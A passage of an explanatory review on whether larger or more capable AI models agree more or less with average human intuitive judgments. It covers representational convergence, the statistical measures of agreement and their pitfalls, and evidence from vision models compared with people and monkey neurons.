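# Does scaling move AI models toward or away from average human intuition?

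## Why might larger models agree more, or less, with people?

When many people answer the same question, their answers form a pattern, such as a mean rating, a majority choice, or a stable spread of opinion. Psychologists collect these patterns to learn how people perceive and think. Machine learning researchers also compare AI models' answers with this *aggregate human judgment*, to find out whether the answers move closer to it or further from it as developers build larger and more able models. Most of the work concerns *intuitive judgments*, the answers that people give quickly and without working anything out. A model's *human-likeness* is the similarity between its answers and people's.

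Typical test items are simple. When people see photographs of a cat, a dog and a hammer and are asked which is the odd one out, nearly everyone picks the hammer. When people rate how typical a bird is on a scale from 1 to 7, they put penguins far below robins on average, although nobody doubts that a penguin is a bird. People find "The cook peeled the onion" plausible and "The onion peeled the cook" implausible. If a driverless car with failed brakes must hit either one pedestrian or five, most people would have it spare the five.

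Some items have a clearer right answer than others. Onions cannot peel anything, so a model with accurate knowledge of the world will reject the sentence in which an onion does the peeling, regardless of what people think of it. No similar fact determines how typical a bird a penguin is, and people who agree on all the facts of the crash can still disagree about whom the car should hit.

### What grows when a model grows

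A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability for each token that could come next. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters (the numerical weights that determine its output) to raise the probabilities of the tokens that actually come next in the training text. A *base model* has had only this training. Given the question about penguins, it continues the text in a likely way, perhaps with an answer or perhaps with more quiz questions.

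*Post-training* turns a base model into an assistant. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2023) describes the usual steps at the time: developers fine-tuned the model on good answers that people had written, and some then used reinforcement learning to reward responses that people were predicted to prefer. Reinforcement learning now also teaches models to solve science problems and write code, according to *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Any of this training can change a model's answer about penguins without changing the model's size.

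*Scale* can mean the number of parameters, the amount of training data, or the training compute, which is the number of arithmetic operations used in training. In 2023 Chang and Bergen put the usual range at 100 million to 500 billion parameters and 5 billion to 1.5 trillion tokens of text. A common rule of thumb for compute is six operations per parameter per token, so training a model with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²³ operations. When researchers compare different sizes of one model family, all trained on the same text, they vary parameters and compute. Comparing last year's model with this year's also varies the training data and post-training.

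*Capability* is how well a model does on tasks with correct answers. It usually rises with scale, but it can also rise without it, because better algorithms, data and training techniques let a model reach the same capability with less compute. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* calls this algorithmic progress. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, collects three estimates of its pace, which imply that the compute needed for a given result halves every six to eight months.

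In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on combinations of public model recipes and text collections from each year from 2019 to 2025. With 10¹⁹ operations of training compute, better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and better recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Commercial models use far more compute, but the result matters for human-likeness because two models of equal size from different years may have learned from very different text.

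Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports Kaplan as saying that most Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that set new performance records. Kaplan attributes this to algorithmic progress and thinks compute alone is not enough to judge a model's capability.

Post-training further weakens the link between scale and capability. Kaplan compares models by their *pretraining loss*, which is lower the better a base model predicts text. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o, o1 and o3 have almost the same loss, about 0.902 to 0.904, but score 127, 142.5 and 149 on Anthropic's internal index of capability. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss, about 0.876, but scores only 137. The index scores come from different test set-ups, as Radar Digital notes, so small gaps may mean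 little, but the 22-point gap between GPT-4o and o3 is harder to attribute to the set-ups. Plotting human-likeness against size or loss can therefore produce a different curve from plotting it against capability, even for the same models.

### The case for convergence

One reason to expect larger models to agree more with people is that pretraining trains them to match human text. If p is the probability distribution over how people continue a text, and q is the model's, then the average loss is H(p) + D(p‖q). The first term is the entropy of human text, which no model can reduce. The second measures how far q is from p, and is zero only when the two are equal. More parameters let a network represent p in finer detail, and more text lets it estimate p with less error. A larger model trained on more text should therefore predict what people write more accurately.

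A model could match human writing perfectly and still differ from the average judgment a survey would find. People rarely write down what everyone takes for granted, and those who write a lot are not a random sample of the public.

Larger models might also come to agree more with people because they learn to model the same world that people judge. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) hypothesize that neural networks, whatever their data and training objective, are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of the cave, whose prisoners see only shadows on a wall. Images and sentences are like those shadows, partial projections of one underlying reality. The hypothesis is about *representations*, the vectors of numbers that a network computes for its inputs. Two networks have similar representations if they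 place the same inputs close together and the same inputs far apart.

Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that did well on a broad set of tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They then took captioned pictures from Wikipedia, fed the pictures to vision models and the captions to language models, and counted how many of each item's nearest neighbours were the same in both kinds of model. Language models that were better at predicting text shared more neighbours with the vision models. Their explanation is that every added task or data point rules out some representations, and a larger network is more likely to be able to form the best of those that remain.

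The convergence argument applies to people only if brains represent the same reality that models converge on. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025) makes this premise explicit and infers that models should then converge on brains too. Its review of 25 brain-imaging studies finds that similarity to brain activity tends to rise with model size, but that size does not fully account for it. When Lin and colleagues, one of the reviewed teams, compared trained models with untrained ones whose vectors had the same length, the benefit of size shrank or even reversed.

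Vector length also complicates the evidence on models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed that many similarity measures rise with the size of the networks even when there is no real similarity between them. When researchers test two unrelated networks with d₁ and d₂ standardised, independent features on n inputs, the squared covariances between their features sum to about d₁d₂/(n − 1) by chance, so wider networks look more alike. Depth has a similar effect, because researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the best match, which gives deeper networks more chances of a high score.

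To correct for accidental matches, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of inputs many times and counted only similarity above the level that shuffling produced. Most of the convergence in global measures then disappeared. The networks still matched in which items lay near each other, but not in how near they were.

That would be enough for the cat, the dog and the hammer. It may not be enough for the penguin, if its typicality depends on its distance from other birds, or for an odd-one-out question about a chair, a tree and a trumpet, where no two are neighbours.

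Researchers still dispute how to read these results. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) attributes much of the disagreement to the choice of criterion. For instance, neighbour overlap falls sharply on larger test sets, at least partly because a fixed number of neighbours then covers a shorter distance. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), a study of language models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, reports that untrained networks are more alike (0.864 on a common global measure) than trained ones (0.612). This suggests that much of the likeness comes from shared architecture. Network width inflates this measure, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

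*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises the disjunction problem, a philosophical objection that matching patterns of similarity cannot establish what a representation stands for. An internal state that occurs for dogs and also for foxes at dusk might represent dogs and sometimes be mistaken, or it might represent "dogs or foxes" and be correct each time. The paper also offers a more modest reading of the hypothesis, in which models may converge on a shared statistical model of whatever structure generates their observations.

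### The case for divergence

On the modest reading, agreement depends heavily on what a system observes, and people and models observe different things. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that systems with different senses may never reach identical representations, since touch, for example, can convey an object's shape but not its colour. People also work under tighter limits. They have small working memories and little time, and they encounter something like 100 million words growing up, while a large model may train on trillions of tokens. Quick human judgments are partly shortcuts suited to those limits. A model without the limits has less need of the shortcuts, and it will learn them in pretraining only to the extent that they are reflected in the data.

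Training also rewards any cue that lowers error, whether or not people use it. An image classifier can recognise penguins partly by the ice behind them, or by a fine texture that no person would notice. It may then be right as often as people are but go wrong on different pictures. *Convergence Without Understanding* compares models to mammals, whose early visual areas are similar across diverse species but whose later systems for planning and decision differ a good deal. If models follow that pattern, similar representations need not lead to similar judgments.

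Accuracy by itself also limits agreement. If the human majority is right on a share m of yes-or-no items and a model is right on a share a, the two can agree on at most 1 − |a − m| of the items. When m is 0.8, a model that is right 60% of the time can match the majority on at most 80% of items, a model that is right 80% of the time could match it on all of them, and a perfect model would match it on 80%. The maximum possible agreement therefore rises as models approach human accuracy and falls as they exceed it. Even if the strongest form of the Platonic hypothesis is true, models can end up diverging from people, because models that converge on an accurate view of the world will disagree with people wherever people are mistaken.

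This arithmetic doesn't apply to penguins and crash dilemmas, which have no correct answers, so a model can't be more accurate than people. Divergence on such items would have to come from different experience, different cues or post-training. The findings so far conflict. *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment* (Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) cites work in which networks' representations of images correlate with human similarity judgments, and other work in which networks that recognise objects better often match people less well.

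### Sharing a judgment, predicting it, and being correct

Some of the conflict may come from the word "agree". A model can *share* people's judgment by giving the same answer they do, *predict* their judgment by accurately stating what they would answer, or be *correct*.

A model can predict people's judgments without sharing them. Suppose a survey asks whether Rome or Philadelphia is farther north, and most people, answering from memory, make the common mistake of saying Philadelphia. A model that also answers Philadelphia shares their judgment and is wrong. A model that answers Rome, but forecasts that most people will say Philadelphia, is right about the geography and predicts people well. Another model might answer Rome and wrongly forecast that most people will too.

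A larger model may learn more about what people write, which should help it most with predicting people's answers. It may also learn more about the world, which should help it answer correctly, but this brings its own answers closer to people's only where people are right.

It is hard to tell whether a base model shares people's intuitions or predicts them, because its rating of the penguin is a continuation that some human writer might have produced, which makes it a kind of forecast. An assistant usually answers as one consistent speaker, so a researcher can ask it separately for its own rating and for its estimate of the public's. Which ability the study measures then depends on how the prompt is worded.

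The choice of items matters just as much. On items that most people get right, a correct model, a human-like model and a good forecaster all give the same answer, so a high score cannot show which one a researcher is testing. Items that most people get wrong can distinguish the three.

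## How is the gap between a model and a population measured?

To find out whether a model shares or predicts people's judgments, researchers need a number that compares its answers with theirs. Which measure they use depends partly on the human data. Studies of bird typicality usually publish one mean rating per bird, surveys publish the share of respondents who chose each option, and picture-naming experiments record who got which picture right. Even with the same data, researchers can choose among several measures, and their choice can change whether a larger model counts as closer to people than a smaller one.

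### Mean ratings

Most studies of ratings report a correlation. If people's mean rating of item i is hᵢ and the model's is mᵢ, and bars mark averages over items, the Pearson correlation is

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(mᵢ − m̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² · Σ(mᵢ − m̄)²]

The Pearson correlation equals 1 when the model's ratings rise in a straight line with people's. The mean absolute error, (1/n) Σ|hᵢ − mᵢ|, is the average distance, in points on the scale, between people's rating hᵢ and the model's rating mᵢ across n items.

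Suppose people and two models rate the plausibility of four sentences from 1 to 7:

| | Ratings | Correlation with people | Mean absolute error |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (means) | 2, 3, 5, 6 | | |
| Small model | 3, 3, 5, 5 | 0.95 | 0.5 |
| Large model | 1, 2, 6, 7 | 0.99 | 1.0 |

The large model is more human-like by correlation, but its absolute error is twice the small model's. It puts the sentences in the right order but exaggerates the differences between them. The exaggeration doesn't affect the correlation, because the formula removes each rater's average and spread. The small model's ratings are close to people's but miss two of the distinctions people make.

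Rescaling can settle the disagreement. Amouyal, Meltzer-Asscher and Berant (2024), in *Large Language Models for Psycholinguistic Plausibility Pretesting*, fitted a straight line that converts a model's ratings into human ones. If each model in the example is rescaled with its best-fitting line, the large model's error falls to 0.19 and the small model's stays at 0.5. This comparison is fair if the aim is to predict people's ratings, but if the aim is to test whether a model gives the same ratings as people, rescaling removes part of the gap the researcher wanted to measure.

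Correlation also depends on which items are in the test. If a test mixes sentences like "The knife had been recently sharpened" with ones like "The shirt had been recently sharpened", any model that can spot the nonsense will correlate highly with people. Amouyal and colleagues found correlations of roughly 0.8 to 0.9 between GPT-4's ratings and people's, but GPT-4 was not good enough at judging whether two sentences were equally plausible, a judgment psychologists need when they design experiments.

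Neither measure captures how much people disagree. If half the raters answer 1 and half answer 7, the mean is 4, and a model that always answers 4 has no error. This omission matters most when researchers compute effect sizes from the model's answers. Cohen's d, a common effect size, is the difference between two groups' means divided by the spread within the groups, so a model with the right means and a quarter of the human spread produces a d four times too large.

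*A Foundation Model to Measure and Predict Human Behaviour* (2026) reports errors of this kind in simulated social science experiments. The average error in d was 0.798 for a Qwen model with 35 billion parameters and between 1.254 and 3.895 for three stronger frontier models. In one experiment, the frontier models' answers did not vary within a condition. The F1 score, a common summary of detection accuracy, obscured the problem because it ignores correct findings of no effect. The four models detected 29 to 31 of the effects that were statistically significant in people, compared with 20 for Chiron, the paper's specially adapted model. But they correctly found no effect in only 2 to 5 of the comparisons where people showed none, compared with 14 for Chiron.

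### Distributions of answers

When the human data include the share of people choosing each option, a researcher can compare whole distributions. Let pᵢ be the share of people who choose option i and qᵢ the model's probability for it. The *total variation distance* is

TV(p, q) = ½ Σ|pᵢ − qᵢ|

Total variation distance is the share of the model's answers that would have to change for their distribution to match the population's. It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no option in common.

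If people split 60/40 on a dilemma, a model that always gives the majority's answer has a distribution of 100/0 and a distance of 0.4. A coin flip has a distance of only 0.1, although its result has nothing to do with the dilemma. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto, 2024) reports the same pattern for real survey questions about politics, values and books. Putting all the probability on each group's most popular answer gave an average distance of 0.71, while spreading it evenly over the options gave 0.36.

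Pretraining a model to match human text reduces the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*, D(p‖q) = Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ/qᵢ). This measure grows without limit as the model's probability for an answer that people give approaches zero. On the 60/40 item it is 0.02 for the coin flip, 1.18 for a model at 99/1, 2.09 for one at 99.9/0.1, and infinite for one at 100/0. Total variation distance rises only from 0.39 to 0.40 across the last three. A few overconfident answers can therefore dominate an average KL divergence while having little effect on an average total variation distance. The *Jensen–Shannon divergence* avoids infinities by averaging the KL divergences of p and q from their midpoint.

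All three measures ignore the order of the options. If everyone rates a sentence 6 out of 7, a model that answers 7 and a model that answers 1 both have a total variation distance of 1 from the population. Absolute error would distinguish them, since the first model is off by 1 point and the second by 5.

### Individual answers

Some researchers score the model on each person's answer instead of aggregating the answers first. If person j answers yⱼ, the average negative log-likelihood is −(1/N) Σ ln q(yⱼ). *Will Scaling Improve Social Simulation with LLMs?* (Ziems, Held and colleagues, 2026) uses this loss for participants' choices in psychology experiments and KL divergence for opinion surveys.

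With many respondents, the loss approaches H(p) + D(p‖q), so it can't fall below H(p), the entropy of people's own answers. On the 60/40 item that minimum is 0.673, and a 50/50 guess scores 0.693, so even a perfect prediction of the population lowers the loss by only 0.02. A small improvement in loss may therefore be most of the improvement available, and comparing losses across experiments requires an estimate of each experiment's minimum.

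Accuracy on individual answers is easier to interpret, but it can give the less realistic model a higher score. If respondents split 60/40 on a question, a model that always picks the majority option matches 60% of them. A model that draws its answers from the true distribution matches only 0.6² + 0.4² = 52%, although its answers would produce a far more realistic simulated survey.

### Right and wrong answers

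For tasks with correct answers, researchers can ask whether a model and a person fail on the same items. Two observers who are each right 80% of the time will often agree by luck, so the raw rate of agreement means little. Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed *error consistency*, which corrects for this. If the observers' accuracies are a and m, independent observers would both be right or both be wrong on a share

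c_exp = am + (1 − a)(1 − m)

of the trials. With c_obs as the share actually observed, error consistency is Cohen's kappa computed on the sequences of right and wrong answers:

κ = (c_obs − c_exp) / (1 − c_exp)

For two observers who are each right on 80% of trials, the agreement expected by chance, c_exp, is 0.68. If they are right or wrong together on 84% of trials, κ is 0.16/0.32, or 0.5. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (Klein, Meven and colleagues, 2025) interprets κ, for two equally accurate observers, as the share of responses that one would have to copy from the other, answering independently the rest of the time, to produce the observed overlap.

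Kappa does not distinguish between different mistakes on the same image, so a person who takes a cat for a dog and a model that takes it for a truck count as consistent. A high kappa also doesn't prove that two observers work in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues treat shared errors as necessary but not sufficient for a shared strategy, and give the example of two sorting algorithms that always return the same list by different steps.

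Accuracy limits all of these agreement scores. On a two-choice item, a model and a person give the same answer when both are right or both are wrong. The share of items on which both are right is at most the smaller of a and m, and the share on which both are wrong is at most 1 minus the larger. Total agreement is therefore at most 1 − |a − m|, the limit used earlier. A perfect model agrees with people only when they are right, which is on a share m of the items. Chance agreement is then also m, so κ is zero however accurate people are.

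The table shows the limits when people are right 80% of the time.

| Model accuracy | Highest possible agreement | Highest possible κ |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 80% | 0.55 |
| 70% | 90% | 0.74 |
| 80% | 100% | 1.00 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.62 |
| 95% | 85% | 0.35 |
| 99% | 81% | 0.08 |
| 100% | 80% | 0 |

If models keep improving on such a task, their κ must eventually fall, even if people also make every error the models still make. A falling κ above human accuracy is therefore weak evidence that models have adopted a less human strategy. Below the limit, though, κ can vary widely at a given accuracy, because its numerator is twice the covariance between the model's successes and people's. Athreya and Malladi (2026), in *More Accurate, Less Human*, had 45 vision models name objects from their silhouettes. In 37% of the pairs of models, the more accurate model had the lower κ.

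To compare models of different accuracy, Klein and colleagues recommend choosing items that people get right half the time. Kappa can then be read as the share of copied responses, whatever the model's accuracy. Accuracy still limits kappa on such items, since a model that is right 75% of the time can reach at most 0.5 and a perfect one scores zero. In *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models*, Wolff, Klein and colleagues (2026) take another approach to a benchmark that rewards both accuracy and error consistency. No model can maximize both, so they computed the best combinations that any set of answers could achieve and compared models with those.

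Kappa is also noisy. Klein and colleagues estimated the noise by repeatedly resampling trials from the data, with replacement, and recalculating kappa each time (bootstrapping). With 400 trials, the 95% interval was about 0.2 wide, roughly the size of the difference between human–human and human–model consistency in a well-known comparison of 52 vision models. In that comparison, every model's interval overlapped its neighbours'. Klein and colleagues advise using at least 1,000 trials per observer. A study with a few hundred trials can show that models differ from people, but a modest trend across five model sizes could easily be due to chance.

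### The best score a model could get

Human averages also contain noise. Another twenty raters would give the penguin a slightly different mean, so even a model that reproduced the true population means would not correlate perfectly with the published ones. The *noise ceiling* is the highest score a model could be expected to reach on a given dataset.

To estimate it for correlations, researchers split the raters into two random halves and correlate the halves' means. Each half has fewer raters than the full sample and is noisier, which the Spearman–Brown formula corrects:

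reliability = 2r / (1 + r)

A split-half correlation of 0.80 gives a reliability of 1.6/1.8, or 0.89. Reliability is the share of the variation in the published means that comes from real differences between items. The highest correlation with those means that a noise-free prediction can be expected to reach is the square root of the reliability, here 0.94.

The correction is easy to skip. Amouyal and colleagues report a correlation of 0.81 between GPT-4 and people on one set of sentences, and they use the uncorrected split-half figure of 0.87 as a rough upper bound. GPT-4 appears to fall 0.06 short of that bound. The correction raises the bound to 0.96 and the shortfall to about 0.16.

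More raters raise the ceiling. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, a guide to collecting word ratings from models, use another form of the same formula to plan studies. To go from a reliability of R to one of 0.8, a study needs 0.8(1 − R)/[0.2R] times as many raters. If 12 raters give 0.6, the study needs 32. (The guide's own example says about 19, which is an arithmetic slip.)

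A model can match the average better than most individuals do, because each person's ratings include quirks and lapses that averaging removes. Suppose any two people's ratings correlate at 0.2, which Conde and colleagues treat as about the low end for rating scales. One person's ratings then correlate with the true mean at √0.2, or 0.45, and the average of four people's ratings correlates with it at 0.71. A model that reaches 0.71 tracks the population mean much better than a typical person does, but a researcher could do as well by averaging the ratings of four people.

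In *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* (2026), GPT-5 rated chatbot answers that contained advertisements. Its ratings correlated with the group's mean more closely than 29 of the 36 participants' ratings did, but only about as closely as the average of two randomly chosen participants' ratings. The second measure, called *rater equivalence*, is more informative than the number of participants a model outperforms. Averaging several GPT-5 ratings helped only slightly, presumably because repeated runs of one model share most of their errors.

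Agreement between individuals is therefore not a true ceiling for a model. Two people in the example correlate at 0.2, but a model that gave the population mean would correlate with each of them at 0.45. A model that exceeds the level of agreement between people may have learned the consensus without resembling any particular person.

The level of agreement among people also depends on how they do the task. *HumanVQA* (2026) tests people and models on questions about images. One participant's pattern of errors matched the consensus of the others with a κ of 0.63 and 0.51 in the two fuller viewing conditions, and 0.37 and 0.39 when viewing was brief. The best models reached about 0.4, which is close to the human level for brief viewing but below it for fuller viewing.

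When the gap is measured as a distance between distributions, disagreement among people sets a noise floor rather than a ceiling. In *LLM Analysis of 150+ Years of German Parliamentary Debates on Migration* (2025), people and models labelled the kinds of solidarity expressed in speeches. With detailed labels, the total variation distance from people was 0.49 for a combination of models, compared with 0.45 between people. The difference was much clearer with broader labels, where the distances were 0.32 and 0.19. The models look nearly human on the detailed labels largely because people disagree so much about them.

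### Drawing an answer out of a model

Before applying any of these formulas, researchers have to get an answer from the model, and this *elicitation* can matter as much as the measure. For sentences, one method adds up the log-probabilities the model gives each token in its context and compares the totals. This method needs no instructions, so it works on base models. But a sentence can also score low because it is long or contains rare words, so researchers compare sentences that differ as little as possible, such as "The nanny tutored the boy" and "The boy tutored the nanny".

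Researchers can also measure a model's judgments by asking it directly. In *Log Probabilities Are a Reliable Estimate of Semantic Plausibility*, Kauf, Lenci and colleagues (2024) compared this method with log-probabilities, using the base and instruction-tuned versions of the 7-billion-parameter model Mistral. Given pairs of one plausible and one implausible sentence, the base version assigned the plausible sentence a higher log-probability 82% of the time, and the tuned version 73%. When a prompt asked which sentence was more plausible, the base version was right 63% of the time and the tuned version 84%. When a prompt defined plausibility and asked for a yes or no, both versions scored 50%, which is chance. Depending on the method, a researcher would conclude that instruction tuning had harmed, improved or not affected the model's sense of plausibility.

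Prompted ratings are also coarse, because a model asked for a number from 1 to 5 tends to return the same whole number for many words. Conde and colleagues recommend averaging the possible ratings, weighted by their probabilities. If a model gives a rating of 3 a probability of 0.1, a 4 a probability of 0.5 and a 5 a probability of 0.4, its most likely answer is 4 but its weighted rating is 4.3. They also warn that if the human ratings were online before the model was trained, the model may be recalling them. Larger models can memorise more, so this contamination could produce an apparent improvement with scale. The safest check is to compare the model with newly collected ratings.

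When the target is a distribution of opinion, a researcher can read off the model's probability for each option, ask it for a long string of sample answers, or ask it to state the percentages. Meister and colleagues compared these methods while asking models to answer as particular groups would:

| Method | GPT-3.5: distance from people | GPT-4: distance from people |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of the options | 0.46 | 0.55 |
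| String of 30 sample answers | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| Stated percentages | 0.29 | 0.23 |

GPT-4 is more capable than GPT-3.5, and its stated percentages are closer to people's answers. But its option probabilities are further from people's answers than GPT-3.5's, and further than an even spread over the options (0.36). The two methods therefore suggest opposite trends. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated percentages because option probabilities are usually much sharper than real opinion.

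*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (Jang, Kim and Lee, 2026) found a similar gap with GPT-4o on 100 questions from American opinion surveys. The distance from the real results was 0.46 when the model gave one answer for each of 100 simulated respondents, and 0.22 when it was asked once for the distribution. The two methods seem to measure different abilities. Stated percentages show how well a model predicts a population's answers, but not whether its own answers are like people's.

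### Establishing a trend

One way to study the effect of scale is to compare models in a controlled suite, where they differ in scale and as little else as possible. Ziems and colleagues tested 85 models with 0.2 to 12 billion parameters, all with the same architecture and trained on text from the same collection. At each of several training budgets between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ operations, some models are larger and others have seen more text. The analysis uses the combination that makes the best use of the compute at each budget. The team fitted a line, log L = α + β log C, where L is the loss on a human task and C is the compute. A negative β means that models predict people better as compute increases. Because the architecture and text collection stay fixed, compute is a credible cause of the improvement.

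Suites like this are small because training them is expensive. The 70-billion-parameter run in the earlier compute example would take 6,000 times as much compute as the largest run here. To study stronger models, researchers use ones that developers have released. Ziems and colleagues added 35 released base models from seven families, with up to 70 billion parameters. Because training methods differ between families, they ordered the models by capability, using the single combination of benchmark scores that best separated them, which accounted for 62% of the variation in the scores.

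In a survey of released models, the more capable ones may be more human-like for reasons other than scale. Newer models tend to be trained on better text, and the largest models in a survey may also be among the newest. Suppose an older family scores 0.50 on human-likeness at 1 billion parameters and 0.45 at 10 billion, and a newer family scores 0.70 at 10 billion and 0.65 at 100 billion. Human-likeness falls with size in both families, but a line through all four models rises. Comparing sizes within each family avoids mistaking the difference between families for an effect of scale. Grouping models by family also makes clear that thirty models from three families are closer to three independent experiments than to thirty.

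Developers often keep the sizes of commercial models secret, which makes the comparison harder still. Athreya and Malladi instead order these models by the developer's product tier, which works reasonably well within one company's range but poorly across companies. A higher price or benchmark score doesn't guarantee human-likeness either. Conde and colleagues got less human-like word ratings from GPT-4.5 than from GPT-4o or the cheaper GPT-4o mini.

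Post-training can create differences that look like effects of size or family. Jang and colleagues asked models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, from three families, to draw answers from simple distributions stated in the prompt. The base models missed the targets by a total variation distance of 0.19 to 0.20, and their instruction-tuned versions missed by 0.34, 0.45 and 0.54. In another family, the distance grew at each stage of post-training. If a developer gives its larger models more post-training, a survey of assistants could show human-likeness falling with size even if size had no effect. Ziems and colleagues studied only base models, partly to avoid this problem, so their trends may not hold for the assistants most people use.

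Researchers can combine the two designs to forecast the gap for larger models, but the forecasts depend on the trend keeping its shape. For survey answers from Myanmar, the best released model in the study had a KL divergence of 0.48, and the controlled suite suggested a fall of 0.25 for every tenfold increase in compute. Ziems and colleagues calculate that the divergence would approach zero with about 83 times the compute. Beyond that point, the same straight line would predict a negative divergence, which is impossible, so the curve has to flatten somewhere, and the data don't show where. Ziems and colleagues advise treating their extrapolations as rough magnitudes.

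## Do more capable vision models recognise objects as people do?

Object recognition has the longest record of such trends, because researchers have compared image classifiers with people and monkeys since the early 2010s. Most of these classifiers learned from ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs sorted into 1,000 categories. A classifier's accuracy is the share of unseen ImageNet photographs it assigns to their labelled category.

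### Early gains

*Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) traces the early optimism to 2013 work by the neuroscientist Daniel Yamins and colleagues. Yamins's team found that units in networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much like neurons in a monkey's inferotemporal (IT) cortex, a late stage of the visual system that supports object recognition. A network trained only to classify objects even matched the neurons better than one trained directly to predict their responses.

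Researchers usually measure this *neural fit* by showing the same images to a monkey and a network. They fit a regression that predicts each neuron's firing from the network's units, then test its predictions on new images. At first, more accurate networks had better neural fit and made more human-like errors. One early analysis found a correlation of 0.92 between networks' ImageNet accuracy and how well they predicted the firing of IT neurons, although the relationship was weaker among the best networks. It seemed that building better classifiers would also produce better models of biological vision.

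### Which parts of an image matter

Two networks can both recognise a penguin, one from its beak and the other from the ice behind it. To learn which parts people rely on, Linsley, Serre and other researchers built an online game called ClickMe. A player sees a photograph and marks the parts that seem most useful for recognising the object. The marked parts appear on a blank canvas, and an image classifier tries to identify the object from them. Combining many players' marks gives a map of how likely each pixel is to be clicked. The maps highlight animals' faces, for example, and the wheels and fronts of cars. They cover 196,499 ImageNet photographs. Clicktionary, an earlier version played by two people, covers only 200 photographs but gives more reliable maps.

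The equivalent for a network is an *attribution map*. For each pixel, researchers calculate how much the network's score for a category would change if that pixel changed slightly. This quantity is called the gradient. The pixels with the largest gradients influence the decision most.

Fel, Felipe and colleagues (2022), in *Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans*, compared the two kinds of map for 84 networks. Each network's score was the rank correlation between its map and the ClickMe map of the same photograph, averaged over photographs and divided by 0.66, the correlation between maps from two random halves of the players. DenseNet121 scored highest, at 38%. Networks more accurate than DenseNet121 tended to score lower. ConvNeXt was the most accurate, at 85.8%, but scored only 22%, the same as BagNet33, which has an accuracy of 63%. Half of the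 networks scored no higher than the average of all ClickMe maps, which mostly marks the centre of the picture whatever the object.

The 0.66 figure is an uncorrected split-half correlation. The Spearman–Brown correction would put the ceiling near 0.89 and lower every network's score by about a quarter, without changing their order. DenseNet121's score would fall to 28%.

Gradients are only one way to explain a network's decision, so Fel and colleagues also tested decisions directly. They showed 199 people photographs with between 1% and 100% of the most important pixels visible, and gave them 550 milliseconds to decide whether each contained an animal. The networks did the same task. Fel and colleagues then compared how quickly people's and networks' accuracy rose as more of the object appeared. Here too, the more accurate networks were less human-like, and BagNet33 came closest to people.

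Some recent networks exceed human accuracy on ImageNet, which could by itself make them less human-like. But ImageNet's labels contain errors, and Fel and colleagues think it equally likely that networks gained accuracy partly by exploiting shortcuts in the dataset.

### The turning point in monkey neurons

Networks' ability to predict neural activity showed a similar turn. Linsley, Rodriguez and colleagues (2023), in *Performance-optimized deep neural networks are evolving into worse models*, tested 135 networks on neural recordings from two monkeys. The monkeys looked at different points of each photograph, so the team could map which parts made neurons fire. More accurate networks tended to predict these maps less well. A small ConvNeXt with 74.3% accuracy predicted them as well as a ResNet with 84.9%. The neurons responded strongly to faces, other objects and things associated with faces,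 whereas the best-fitting units in highly accurate networks often responded to the background.

These recordings cover only 28 photographs and come from brain areas chosen for their response to faces. But the team found the same decline in three other sets of recordings on Brain-Score, a public benchmark of how well models predict brain responses.

In their 2025 article, Linsley and colleagues place the turning point on Brain-Score near 70% ImageNet accuracy. Neural fit rose with accuracy up to that point, where the best network explained about half of the variation in the neurons' responses, and then declined. For ClickMe maps, the turning point was a ResNet trained to resist images altered to fool it. They also tested hundreds of released networks on a corrected version of ImageNet that five people had spent a year being tested on. 111 networks performed within the human range and four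 did better than people. One of the four, EVA-02 from 2023, fitted monkey neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

The published trend lines follow the best-fitting networks at each level of accuracy, so they show a falling upper limit. Many less accurate networks also fit poorly. The analysis gives little reason to think that size itself causes the decline. Below the turning point, accuracy and the amount of training data helped to explain neural fit. Above it, no design choice, including the number of parameters, the number of layers and the type of training data, explained the differences in fit. If size were the cause, the number of parameters should have explained some of the differences.

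*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses a different measure, which compares the decisions decoded from a network with those decoded from a monkey's brain, image by image. Networks with higher ImageNet accuracy were less similar to the monkeys.

### Scaling laws with a different answer

In *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, Gokce and Schrimpf (2025) trained more than 600 networks to isolate the effect of scale. They varied the architecture, the number of parameters and the number of training images, from one per category to the full dataset. They measured how well each network fit neural activity in four visual areas of the monkey brain. To compare behaviour, they correlated each network's pattern of confusions between objects with that of primates on 240 images.

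With training compute C in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves for behaviour and neural fit are

S_behaviour = 1 − 1.4 / C^0.06

S_neural = 0.48 − 0.55 / C^0.16

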